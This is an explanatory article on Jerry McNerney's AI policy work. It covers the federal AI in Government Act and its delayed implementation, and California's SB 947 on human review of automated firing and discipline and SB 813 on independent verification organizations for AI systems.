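# Jerry McNerney's work on AI policy, from Congress to the California Senate

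## McNerney's career and AI work in Congress

Jerry McNerney, a Democrat and former wind-energy engineer, represented part of northern California in the US House of Representatives from January 2007 to January 2023 and has represented the 5th District in the California State Senate since December 2024. In Congress he co-chaired the Artificial Intelligence Caucus and wrote the House version of the AI in Government Act, a 2020 law on how federal agencies buy and use AI. In Sacramento he wrote two AI bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 947 covers human review when employers use software in firing or disciplining workers, and SB 813 covers independent assessment of AI systems. Newsom had vetoed SB 7, the first version of SB 947. The California laws deal with private companies, while the federal law binds only the government.

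McNerney earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of New Mexico in 1981 and then went into wind power. According to his Senate office's *Senate District 05 Newsroom*, he spent more than 20 years as an engineer and consultant in clean energy. He won his House seat in 2006, on his second try, by beating the Republican incumbent Richard Pombo. In a 2022 exit interview, Roll Call's *Congress is about to lose its science guy*, he said that after 16 years he was "not even a chairman of a subcommittee yet". A caucus is one of the few ways a member without a committee to run can promote an issue.

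### The Congressional AI Caucus

A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members who share an interest. It can arrange for members and their staff to meet with experts, and it can show that an idea has support in both parties. It cannot subpoena a witness, amend a bill or send one to the floor, because those powers belong to committees and to the chamber as a whole.

John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, founded the AI Caucus in 2015 and relaunched it in May 2017 with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as co-chair, according to his office's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*. Its stated aim was to inform policymakers about the technical, economic and social effects of AI, and its motto was "Educate then Legislate". Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) noted that the caucus was unusual in having no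 clear legislative agenda. Even the FUTURE of AI Act, which Delaney and Olson introduced in December 2017, would mainly have set up a federal advisory committee to study AI.

Delaney left the House at the end of 2018. Rep. Pete Olson promised to stay on for the next Congress in *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, which his office issued on the day the two men appeared together at an Axios event. Axios (2018) published its video of the event on 4 December. McNerney became the AI Caucus's Democratic co-chair for the Congress that opened in January 2019, and GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs* introduced him as the new co-chair alongside Olson. After Olson retired, Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, replaced him. McNerney was still co-chair in September 2022, a few months before he left Congress.

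Most of the Congressional AI Caucus's work was discussion, by design. IBM hosted the relaunched caucus's first briefing in June 2017, and one of the company's senior vice presidents attended. Under McNerney and Gonzalez, the caucus and a nonprofit called SeedAI began AI Across America, a series of forums on bringing AI education, training and research to more parts of the country. The caucus had no money of its own, so it relied on outside expertise, some of it from an industry that Congress might later want to regulate. FedScoop reported that the caucus also did more technical work, on a common vocabulary for AI, with House committees and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. McNerney wanted to know whether NIST could set standards that would expose the biases in a dataset, and whether it could run a program to test algorithms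 for bias.

The caucus's effect is hard to judge, because briefings leave little record and no law came out of the caucus itself. According to FedScoop, McNerney hoped its work would open the way for more bills like the one he was already sponsoring.

### The AI in Government Act

A bipartisan group of senators first introduced a version of that bill in 2018, and did so again in 2019. McNerney and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the House bill, H.R. 2575, on 8 May 2019, according to Vote Smart's *Reps. McNerney and Meadows Introduce Legislation to Advance Federal Government's AI Adoption* (2019).

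The House took up the bill on 14 September 2020 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for widely supported bills that limits debate to forty minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. No member spoke against it in the debate, which is printed in the Congressional Record as *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, cited a Deloitte estimate that automation could save the government up to 1.2 billion working hours and $41 billion a year. He also argued that President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI had promoted the technology without setting rules to hold agencies accountable for using it, and that this bill would fill that gap. McNerney presented the bill as a way to adopt AI both faster and more carefully. It passed on a voice vote, so there is no tally.

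The bill then waited on the Senate's calendar. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican and one of its Senate sponsors, called it the "most significant AI policy change ever passed by Congress" in a statement carried by Vote Smart. His description reflects how little Congress had done on AI by 2020. Congress included the text in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, the large year-end spending law, which took effect on 27 December 2020.

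The Act gave work to three agencies. In the text that the House passed, their duties were as follows.

- **The General Services Administration (GSA)**, which handles much of the government's purchasing and technology, had to run an AI Center of Excellence. The center would convene experts, publish information about agencies' AI projects and advise agencies on buying and using AI. Congress told GSA to staff it as far as possible with people already on the federal payroll.
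- **The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)**, the White House office that supervises the agencies, had 270 days to send every agency head a memorandum. It had to cover policy on acquiring and using AI, ways to remove barriers to its use while protecting civil rights and liberties, and good practice for finding and reducing discrimination. OMB also owed a public draft within 180 days, a template for agencies' plans, and updates every two years for a decade. Once the memorandum was out, each agency had 180 days to publish a plan for following it or a statement that it neither used AI nor expected to.
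- **The Office of Personnel Management (OPM)**, the government's personnel office, had 18 months to list the skills that AI jobs need, count the federal employees in such jobs and forecast how many each agency would need in two and in five years. It also had to create an "occupational series" for AI work or update an existing one. A series is an official job category, with its own rules on titles and qualifications.

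### Late and missing work

Three years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that GSA had met its duty and that OMB and OPM had not. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the AI center to the fall of 2019, more than a year before the Act became law, so Congress had in effect ordered GSA to keep a center it already had.

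OMB's delay did the most damage because other duties depended on its memorandum. The public draft was due in June 2021 and the final memorandum that September. OMB published the draft in November 2023 and the final version, M-24-10, in March 2024, about two and a half years late. Agencies could not write their plans for following the guidance until it was issued. Under the Act's timetable, those plans would have been due by March 2022; the law firm Steptoe gives the actual deadline as 24 September 2024. As of May 2024, OMB had still not supplied the template.

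The timing suggests that the statute alone did not prompt OMB to act. The draft appeared days after President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, and *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023) cited the order alongside the Act. McNerney's bill set no penalty for missing a deadline, so an agency that ignored one could expect little more than a critical audit.

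OPM did only part of its job, and did it late. It published its list of skills, with 43 general competencies and 14 technical ones, in July 2023, a year after the deadline, and finished the headcount and forecasts by the spring of 2024. It never created the job series. Hinton (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, argued that AI work spans many occupations, including data science, mathematics and software engineering. OPM therefore let agencies add "Artificial Intelligence" in parentheses to the existing job titles of employees who do AI work most of the time.

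OPM held that this guidance met the Act's requirements. GAO disagreed because OPM had neither established a series nor updated one. GAO's reading of the statute is better, since those were the two options Congress had given. OPM may have had a point on the substance, because a single category would be an awkward fit for a skill that was spreading into so many jobs by 2024. But McNerney had told the House that a new series would make it easier to hire AI experts, and OPM did not create one.

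GAO made 35 recommendations in 2023 and reported that agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025. GAO's earlier status notes list three of those four as closed, and the fourth was for the Department of Transportation. The two recommendations based on the AI in Government Act, one on OMB's guidance and one on OPM's job series, were therefore still open more than four years after the act passed.

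Under the Act's terms, the section on GSA's center expired after five years, in December 2025. OMB must still update its guidance, next by April 2027 and then every two years until 2037.

### What the White House did with the Act

The AI in Government Act has been more useful as a source of legal authority than for setting deadlines. When OMB was preparing M-24-10, one commenter doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop using AI that broke the memorandum's risk rules. OMB (2024) answered that the power came from the AI in Government Act and the 2022 Advancing American AI Act. The House debate had focused on efficiency and talent, not on this use of the bill.

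In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order and directed OMB to revise the memorandum. The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), came out in April 2025. It puts more weight on speed but still cites McNerney's Act as authority for its safeguards on privacy, civil rights and discrimination. Agencies must apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant effects when deployed. If they cannot reduce the risks properly, they must stop using the system.

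The Act specifies which topics the guidance must cover but lets the OMB director decide how strict it should be. McNerney had said on the House floor that agencies' plans must deal with privacy. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* reports that GAO later found privacy risks that OMB's guidance did not fully address.

### From federal agencies to private companies

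All of this concerns the government's own conduct. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that M-25-21 legally binds only agencies, although it may affect companies that sell to the government through their contracts. The AI in Government Act places no obligations on a bank that uses software to screen job applicants or a warehouse that uses it to rank workers.

Rules for private firms are harder to write and pass than rules for federal departments. The President's budget office can instruct a department, but a legislature that wants to bind employers has to define which employers and software the law covers, choose a penalty and assign someone to enforce it, usually while the affected companies lobby against the bill. McNerney saw one such effort stall in Washington. In the 2022 interview with Roll Call, he regretted that Congress would probably not pass a privacy law that year, though he also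 thought the proposed bill was not yet good enough.

After leaving Congress, McNerney worked on AI and energy policy at the law firm Pillsbury, though he is not a lawyer. In 2024 he won the state Senate seat for San Joaquin County and the Tri-Valley, the inland part of Alameda County, and arrived in Sacramento with a placeholder AI bill. By then his worries had shifted somewhat. In 2022 he had dismissed the idea of AI as "some big mind that's going to take over the world" and named lost jobs as the risk. In *Lawmakers gear up for more debate on AI in the new session*, jobs were still his first concern, but he also wanted to be sure that AI "doesn't act on its own in a way that would be destructive".

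### How a California bill becomes law

California's legislature, which has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly, works in two-year sessions that begin after the November election in each even-numbered year. A senator's bill, numbered with the prefix SB, starts in the Senate, where one or more policy committees hear it. A bill that doesn't pass its first house in the first year can still pass it in the second, but only until 31 January. SB 813 came close to that deadline. Sen. McNerney's office announced on 27 January 2026 that the Senate had passed it by 31 votes to 7.

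Bills that would cost the state money also go to the appropriations committee of each house. If a bill's expected cost is above a fairly low threshold, the committee moves it to the "suspense file" and later decides on all the bills in the file in one rapid hearing, without testimony. Many bills die there, and members don't have to explain why. Authors often accept amendments to get a bill off the file.

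An ordinary bill needs the votes of a majority of all members to pass a house, which is 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, and then goes through the same steps in the other house. If the second house amends it, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. He has about a month to act on the many bills that pass in the last days of the year's session, and Newsom used all of it on McNerney's workplace bills, vetoing SB 7 on 13 October 2025 and signing SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house but has not done so in decades, so a legislator whose bill is vetoed normally introduces a new one.

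A California bill is "chaptered" once it has become law and the Secretary of State has given it a chapter number in that year's statutes. Most chaptered bills take effect on the following 1 January.

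## Human review of firing and discipline: SB 7 and SB 947

SB 7 and SB 947 were McNerney's attempts to stop California employers from leaving firing and discipline to software. Both bills bar employers from acting on a computer's output alone and require a person to check the output when it is the main basis for the decision. SB 7 would also have covered independent contractors and required employers to tell workers in advance about many kinds of workplace software. SB 947, which Newsom signed, omits both provisions and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

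### Sole reliance, primary reliance and assistance

The two bills define an automated decision system (ADS) in the same words. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), an ADS is any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary judgment and materially affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators, databases and some other everyday tools, but it is broad enough to include a fairly simple program that ranks workers by speed.

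An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the system's output. Both bills ban relying solely on the output to fire or discipline a worker. If the employer relies primarily on the output but a person takes part in the decision, someone must review the case. If the output is only one factor among several, neither bill requires a review. The bills do not define "solely" or "primarily", so the Labor Commissioner and the courts will have to decide what those terms mean under SB 947.

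An employer would violate both bills if its warehouse system flagged a worker who had been at 82% of quota for three weeks and then fired the worker with no human involved.

The employer also violates both bills if a supervisor approves the dismissal with a click and looks at nothing else. SB 7 required the reviewer to examine the output and to compile and review any other relevant information. The chaptered text of SB 947, reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy in *SB 947* (2026), requires the employer to have a human "corroborate the decision". A click meets neither requirement, and the Labor Commissioner could also treat it as sole reliance on the output, since nothing else supports the dismissal.

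If the supervisor first checks the personnel file and peer reviews, that satisfies SB 7, and the dismissal can go ahead whatever the documents show. Under SB 947, the employer also may not use the 82% figure to dismiss the worker if the supervisor concludes that it is misleading, for example because the file shows that the worker spent those three weeks training a new colleague.

SB 947 is also weaker than SB 7 in that it lets the reviewer corroborate a decision from the same data the system used. A supervisor who opened the scan records, confirmed that they came to 82% and stopped there would probably comply. That check would catch an arithmetic error but could easily miss a faulty scanner or an unreasonable quota. SB 7 required the reviewer to look at other relevant information if there was any, and most employers have at least a personnel file.

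A reviewer who always agrees with the system could comply with SB 7 by going through the other information each time, and with SB 947 by finding actual support for each decision. Neither bill requires the reviewer to have training, enough time or the power to overrule the system.

SB 947 makes rubber-stamp reviews riskier for employers by shifting the burden of proof. Once an investigator shows that an employer used an ADS in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A company whose reviewers agreed with every flag and kept no notes would struggle to show either.

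### SB 7 as it passed in September 2025

The Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 votes to 17 on 11 September 2025, and the Senate agreed to the final version by 28 to 9 the next day. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 7*, Assembly amendments had already removed workers' rights to appeal a decision, correct their data and sue. The amendments also removed a ban on predicting workers' behavior and the rules for companies that sell the software.

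Much of what remained required employers to give notice. They had to tell workers about an ADS at least 30 days before first using it, or by 1 April 2026 if it was already in use. The duty applied to any system used in an "employment-related decision", which included pay, schedules, task assignments and training as well as firing. Each notice had to describe the kinds of decisions and data involved, name the system's creator and explain any quota it set or measured. Employers also had to keep a list of their systems and, if they used one in hiring, tell applicants.

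The bill barred employers from using an ADS to infer a worker's protected status, such as race or disability, or to profile or punish workers for exercising their legal rights. It also barred them from using customer ratings as the only or main input for a system that made employment decisions. That rule mattered most to drivers and other gig workers. The bill covered them by including independent contractors and by referring to "deactivation", which means shutting a worker out of an app.

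After relying mainly on an ADS to fire or discipline a worker, an employer would have had to give the worker a written notice and a person to contact. The worker could have asked once a year for a copy of the last 12 months of data behind such decisions. The Labor Commissioner would have enforced the bill, and public prosecutors could also have brought cases. The civil penalty would have been a flat $500.

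### The veto, objection by objection

In his veto message of 13 October 2025, printed in the California Senate's *Governor’s Vetoes* (2025), Newsom accepted that unregulated use of an automated decision system (ADS) could harm workers, but he gave three reasons for rejecting SB 7. McNerney responded mostly through the redrafting of SB 947. The unions had already made their case during the debate on SB 7.

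Newsom objected first to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, gave basic scheduling and workflow software as examples. The text of SB 7 supports his objection, since a hospital that used a program to recommend shifts would probably have owed a notice to every nurse on the schedule. The unions argued that notices would make these systems more transparent, and supporters of SB 947 later complained in a letter of the "secrecy" of workplace technologies. Employers could have sent the notices by email, so the cost to most businesses would have been modest, but it is less clear how much workers would have gained from a notice about shift software. McNerney dropped the advance notice requirement from SB 947.

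Newsom also found the restrictions on use too broad. In his message he gave the example of the rule on customer ratings, which he said would remove "a potentially valuable tool for rewarding high-performing employees". Business groups had made a similar point about contractors, for whom ratings may be the only measure of performance. The unions replied that the bill targeted uses that were potentially discriminatory, invasive or unproven. Newsom somewhat overstated the loss, since SB 7 would still have let employers use ratings alongside other inputs, but McNerney gave way on this point too.

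Newsom's last objection was that forthcoming privacy regulations would partly deal with automated firing and discipline. He wrote that the state should see how well they worked before passing a new law. McNerney disagreed, arguing in a statement quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) that "there are currently no safeguards" to prevent machines from unjustly or illegally affecting workers' livelihoods.

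### What state regulations already covered

That was an exaggeration, because California already had rules on both privacy and discrimination. State law directs the California Privacy Protection Agency to regulate businesses' use of automated decision technology, and the agency completed its rules in September 2025. The rules require a business to tell people when it uses such technology for a significant decision, such as firing, and to explain the result on request. People can opt out in some cases.

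The privacy rules do not ban dismissal by software. They apply only to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, which excludes public employers and many small firms. They treat a decision as automated unless the human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. This test of human involvement is stricter than the one in SB 947, but a business that passes it does not have to follow the rules on automated decisions.

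The Fair Employment and Housing Act bars employers from firing or mistreating people because of race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics. Regulations in force since October 2025 make clear that this applies when an employer uses an ADS. The regulations would help a warehouse worker whose quota didn't allow for a disability, but not one who lost the job because of a broken scanner.

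Newsom was therefore right that the regulations covered part of the problem, but no state rule required a person to check an automated decision before an employer fired someone.

### SB 947 as enacted

In early 2026, McNerney introduced SB 947, which was narrower than SB 7 in some ways and stricter in others. His office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* described the bill as requiring independent verification whenever an automated decision system (ADS) assisted in a decision to fire or discipline someone. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, he told legislators that people who apply "judgment, context, and compassion" should make these decisions.

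The bill lost much of that strictness in the legislature. In June 2026 it still required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation when an employer relied mainly on an ADS, but the final text requires only corroboration. The digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that early versions let workers sue for damages, a right that later amendments removed. Other amendments changed "worker" to "employee" and replaced the right to a copy of one's data with a right to a description of it. The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day.

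| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days, plus notice to job applicants | None |
| Sole reliance | Banned in discipline, firing and deactivation | Banned in discipline and firing |
| Primary reliance | A human reviews the output and any other relevant information | A human corroborates the decision, from the system's own data or other information |
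| Output that the reviewer finds wrong or cannot corroborate | No rule | The employer may not use it |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No specific limit |
| Notice after the decision | Use of an ADS, a contact person, the right to data, the ban on retaliation | The same, plus a statement that a human corroborated the output |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months, once a year | A "meaningful, objective description" |
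| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once someone shows that it used an ADS |
| Enforcement | The Labor Commissioner must enforce; public prosecutors may | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |
| Exemption for federal work | Any regulatory or contractual requirement | Aircraft development, national security, military, space and defense |
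| Union contracts | May waive the rules | May waive the rules |
| Start | Notices on existing systems due 1 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

The new notice makes the corroboration rule somewhat harder to evade, because an employer that skipped the check would have to put a false statement in writing. The change in data access helps employers more than workers. The worker at 82% of quota might spot the afternoon when the scanner was down in a copy of the scan records, but a description of the data might not show it.

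SB 947 requires a human to corroborate the decision when the employer relies mainly on a system, but it does not say that the same person must make the decision. The title of a guide for employers by the law firm CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), is therefore slightly stronger than the statute. Fisher Phillips (2026) read the bill as introduced to require a "natural person" to make the final decision, but the enacted text does not require this.

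The redrafting fully met Newsom's objections on notices and customer ratings, but not his objection about overlap. SB 947 excuses employers from duplicate notices under other state laws, though the privacy agency's rules still apply alongside its own. Businesses already using automated decision technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with those rules, so when Newsom signed the bill, the state could not yet have done the assessment he had called for a year earlier.

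### The ban on predicting behavior

SB 947 lost its ban on predicting workers' behavior. The version the Senate approved in May 2026 barred systems that use workers' personal information to "predict" what they will do, according to *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The ban was still in the bill in late June, when the text defined predictive behavior analysis as any system that predicts a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions". McNerney had defended the ban by arguing that no one should be punished for things they haven't done. The Assembly had removed a similar ban from SB 7 the year before.

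The narrow clause that remains bars an employer from using an ADS to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". SB 7 and the June version of SB 947 had "or" where the final text has "and". The Assembly committee described a product called Perceptryx, which analyzes surveys and personnel data to find groups of workers likely to unionize. SB 7 would probably have made it illegal just to use such a tool to predict who would join a union, but the enacted clause apparently allows the prediction if the employer does not then act against the workers. The clause does not cover software that forecasts who is likely to quit.

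### The union and employer cases

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills. It argued that employers use automated systems to raise productivity and cut costs, while workers suffer from the errors and the pressure. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, told BenefitsPRO (2025), a trade publication, that "bosses should have souls". The coalition behind SB 947 pointed to Amazon warehouses, where it said algorithmic quotas had forced workers to skip bathroom breaks. That example is a better argument for regulating quotas than for human review of firing, and California had already passed a law against such quotas in 2021. A better example for SB 947 is the Assembly committee's account of a company whose AI cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. The drivers wrongly lost bonuses, and a person who watched the video might have noticed the mistake.

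The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. After the veto of SB 7, CalChamber (2025) criticized that bill's "sweeping approach" and offered to work on something more targeted. It then opposed SB 947. In June 2026, its coalition argued that the bill regulated low-risk uses, would raise costs for employers and consumers, and would expose even the smallest businesses to costly litigation over any misstep. The coalition also complained that McNerney had restored provisions the Assembly had removed from SB 7.

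Later amendments addressed much of this. The final bill does not cover contractors or general prediction, gives workers no right of their own to sue, and requires human review only where an employer relies mainly on the system. The definition of an ADS is as broad as before, but most of the duties now apply only to firing and discipline.

The coalition's warning about penalties is harder to assess. A $500 penalty is small compared with the cost of defending a wrongful-dismissal case, but it applies per violation. A company that let software fire 200 people could owe $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. The Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and attorney's fees in a civil case.

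It is uncertain how often the state will bring such cases. The Labor Commissioner's office estimated that SB 7 would cost at least about $603,000 in the first year. California has nearly 17 million wage and salary workers, but the office said it would need more money to handle "more than a few dozen" complaints a year.

State senator Choi (2025) made a different objection in *Veto Request*, that SB 7 let unions waive its rules in their contracts while other employers had to follow them. SB 947 keeps that exemption. The contract must explicitly waive the law and provide its own protection from algorithmic management, so a union can't simply trade the protection away for higher pay.

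### How common automated discipline is

Nobody has a good count of how many workers software has fired. The figure that supporters of SB 947 cited most prominently comes from a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing site. It found that 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, including raises, layoffs and firings, and that 20% of those let AI make final decisions without human input. Taken at face value, that is about 12% of all managers. But the figure combines raises with dismissals, so it can't be used to count firings.

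McNerney cited more than 550 "bossware" products on the market and said that some had led to mistaken firings. That count does not show how employers use the products. The Assembly Appropriations Committee wrote that it did not know how many state agencies used such systems for employment decisions.

### The signing

The bill was narrower, and Newsom also had political reasons to sign it. Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reported that in February 2026 union leaders from Nevada and other early primary states said he would have to be tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support for a presidential run. By Johnson's count in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), he signed seven of nine union-backed AI bills, including limits on AI in patient care, and vetoed the other two, both on health care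 workers. Because the pressure and the redrafting came in the same year, we can't tell which mattered more to him.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory on the day of the signing, but Gonzalez was less satisfied with SB 947 itself. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an earlier version of Johnson's article, reported that the bill had lost its provisions for appeals, private lawsuits and coverage of contractors, and quoted Gonzalez saying "it should be a stronger bill".

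## Independent assessment of AI and legal liability: SB 813

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) will decide which private organizations are qualified to assess the risks of AI systems and designate them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). AI developers may hire an IVO but do not have to. McNerney's first version, in March 2025, would also have given developers a defense against injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their systems. He dropped that defense in January 2026, after strong opposition, and Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

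### The expert report and SB 53

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safeguards from developers of the most powerful AI models. At his request, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models studied how the state should make policy for such systems. Its March 2025 report recommended more transparency and third-party assessment. McNerney announced SB 813 the following week, and his office cited the report in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

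The legislature first passed SB 53, a 2025 transparency law by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. An earlier draft would have required them to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. According to the committee analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators removed that clause and cut audit requirements from several other AI bills. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed standards and no way to hold bad auditors accountable, a gap SB 813 is meant to fill.

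### Three versions of the bill

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. McNerney replaced the whole text on 26 March. The new version, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), would have the Attorney General designate one or more private multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) for three years at a time. Each MRO would write its own safety standards, audit developers against them, and issue or withdraw certificates. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI models that act on their own. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not change it.

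The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025. On 5 January 2026, McNerney amended it to give the Attorney General's role to a new AI standards commission within the state's Government Operations Agency. He also renamed the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs would still certify systems and set their own standards, including the acceptable level of risk. The commission would designate IVOs, compare their standards and advise state agencies. The Senate passed this version, which had no liability shield, later that month.

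In June McNerney amended the bill so that the commission would write the standards itself, at a lower level to test compliance with state law and a higher level to test best practice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* described the IVOs that would apply the higher standards as "effectively super-auditors". Encode, an AI safety group, wanted the legislature to choose some of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and the state's technology department warned of overlap with SB 53. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated the cost at tens of millions of dollars. On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and both levels of standards from the bill, probably in part because of the cost.

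On 30 August, the Assembly passed what remained of the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed the same day by 37 to 0.

| | March 2025 | January 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates assessors | The Attorney General | A new state commission | GovOps |
| Who sets standards for AI systems | Each MRO | Each IVO, under a plan the commission approves | No state body; each IVO proposes its own methods, and working groups help identify standards |
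| Who assesses | MROs | IVOs | IVOs |
| What the assessor issues | A certificate it can withdraw | A certificate it can withdraw | An assessment, with no official certificate |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |
| What a developer gains in court | An affirmative defense | Nothing specified | An audit counts as relevant evidence |

### Immunity, defense or presumption

Descriptions of the first version differ on the kind of protection it offered. Immunity means that a person is not liable for certain harms at all. An affirmative defense defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves every part of it, but the defendant has to raise the defense and prove the facts behind it. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is weaker, because the court assumes the defendant was careful, but only until the plaintiff produces contrary evidence.

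The March 2025 text expressly created an affirmative defense. It applied if an MRO's certificate was in force at the time of the injury, and it did not cover intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called it "civil immunity". That was the wrong legal term but a fair description of the effect, since a certified company could establish the defense by producing its certificate. The defense was not limited to developers, so a business that used a certified system could also have relied on it.

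At the committee's hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that applied only to developers. The bill contained that presumption from 1 May 2025 until he deleted it in January 2026.

### One lawsuit under each version

Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot that an outside body has assessed updates the chatbot and skips its usual dosage tests. A week later, the chatbot tells a patient to take far too much of a drug. The patient ends up in the hospital and sues for negligence.

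Under the March 2025 text, the patient would lose if the certificate was still valid, even if the patient proved that the developer was careless. Each MRO had to specify which updates would require a new certificate, so the old one might have remained valid after a minor update. A clinic that supplied the chatbot could use the same defense. The Attorney General could revoke the MRO's designation over a significant harm, but that would not compensate the patient.

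Under the May 2025 presumption, the court would start by assuming that the developer took reasonable care. The patient could rebut this with the records of the missing tests, and if the judge accepted them as contrary evidence, the jury would decide the case. A plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would mostly have hurt patients with little evidence.

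The January 2026 text had no rule for lawsuits, so ordinary law would apply. The developer could offer its certificate as evidence that it had taken care, and the patient could challenge that evidence.

The trial would be much the same under the enacted law. Under section 8898.4, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the jury its audit, and the patient can reply that the auditor examined the chatbot before the update. The audit might also help the patient if, for example, the auditor had warned the developer to test every update. Under the same section, failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

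Two points in section 8898.4 may lead to disputes in court. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that the bill did not define the "identified" standards. The section also refers to an audit, while the law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO's assessment of how dangerous a model is may not fit that definition, and a judge would have to decide whether the section applies.

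### The case for the first version

McNerney and his supporters argued that legislatures were too slow to write technical rules for AI and that independent experts would write better ones. They also argued that developers would accept those rules in return for legal protection, and that competition among the certifying bodies would keep standards high.

McNerney said that experts could adapt "more nimbly" than the legislature. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, compared asking today's policymakers to design a system for governing advanced AI to asking the ancient Greeks for a Beethoven sonata. SB 813 itself took more than 18 months and several rewrites, which lends them some support. But slow lawmaking does not by itself justify new private regulators. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to build on existing standards bodies such as the International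 Organization for Standardization, as some state agencies already do. That might be slow too, since the Chamber of Commerce later praised such bodies for gathering experts "over many years".

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, thought the bill would combine private expertise with public oversight. Critics doubted the oversight. The Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO, apparently even if none of the applicants was good enough, and would learn about an MRO's independence largely from the MRO's audit of itself. A coalition of consumer and technology-policy groups objected that the bill would "privatize government regulatory authority". The Chamber of Commerce worried instead that MROs would shut industry out.

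Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, was the bill's sponsor, the outside group that backs a bill and lobbies for it. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as MROs and that it was one of them. Fathom therefore stood to benefit from the role it was asking the state to create, though that does not refute its arguments. It defended the model by citing the Financial Accounting Standards Board, NIST's cybersecurity frameworks and the LEED ratings for green buildings. These are mixed precedents. LEED is a private, voluntary scheme, but NIST is a government agency, and federal regulators require public companies to follow the accounting board's rules. None of the three protects a company from lawsuits by people its product has injured.

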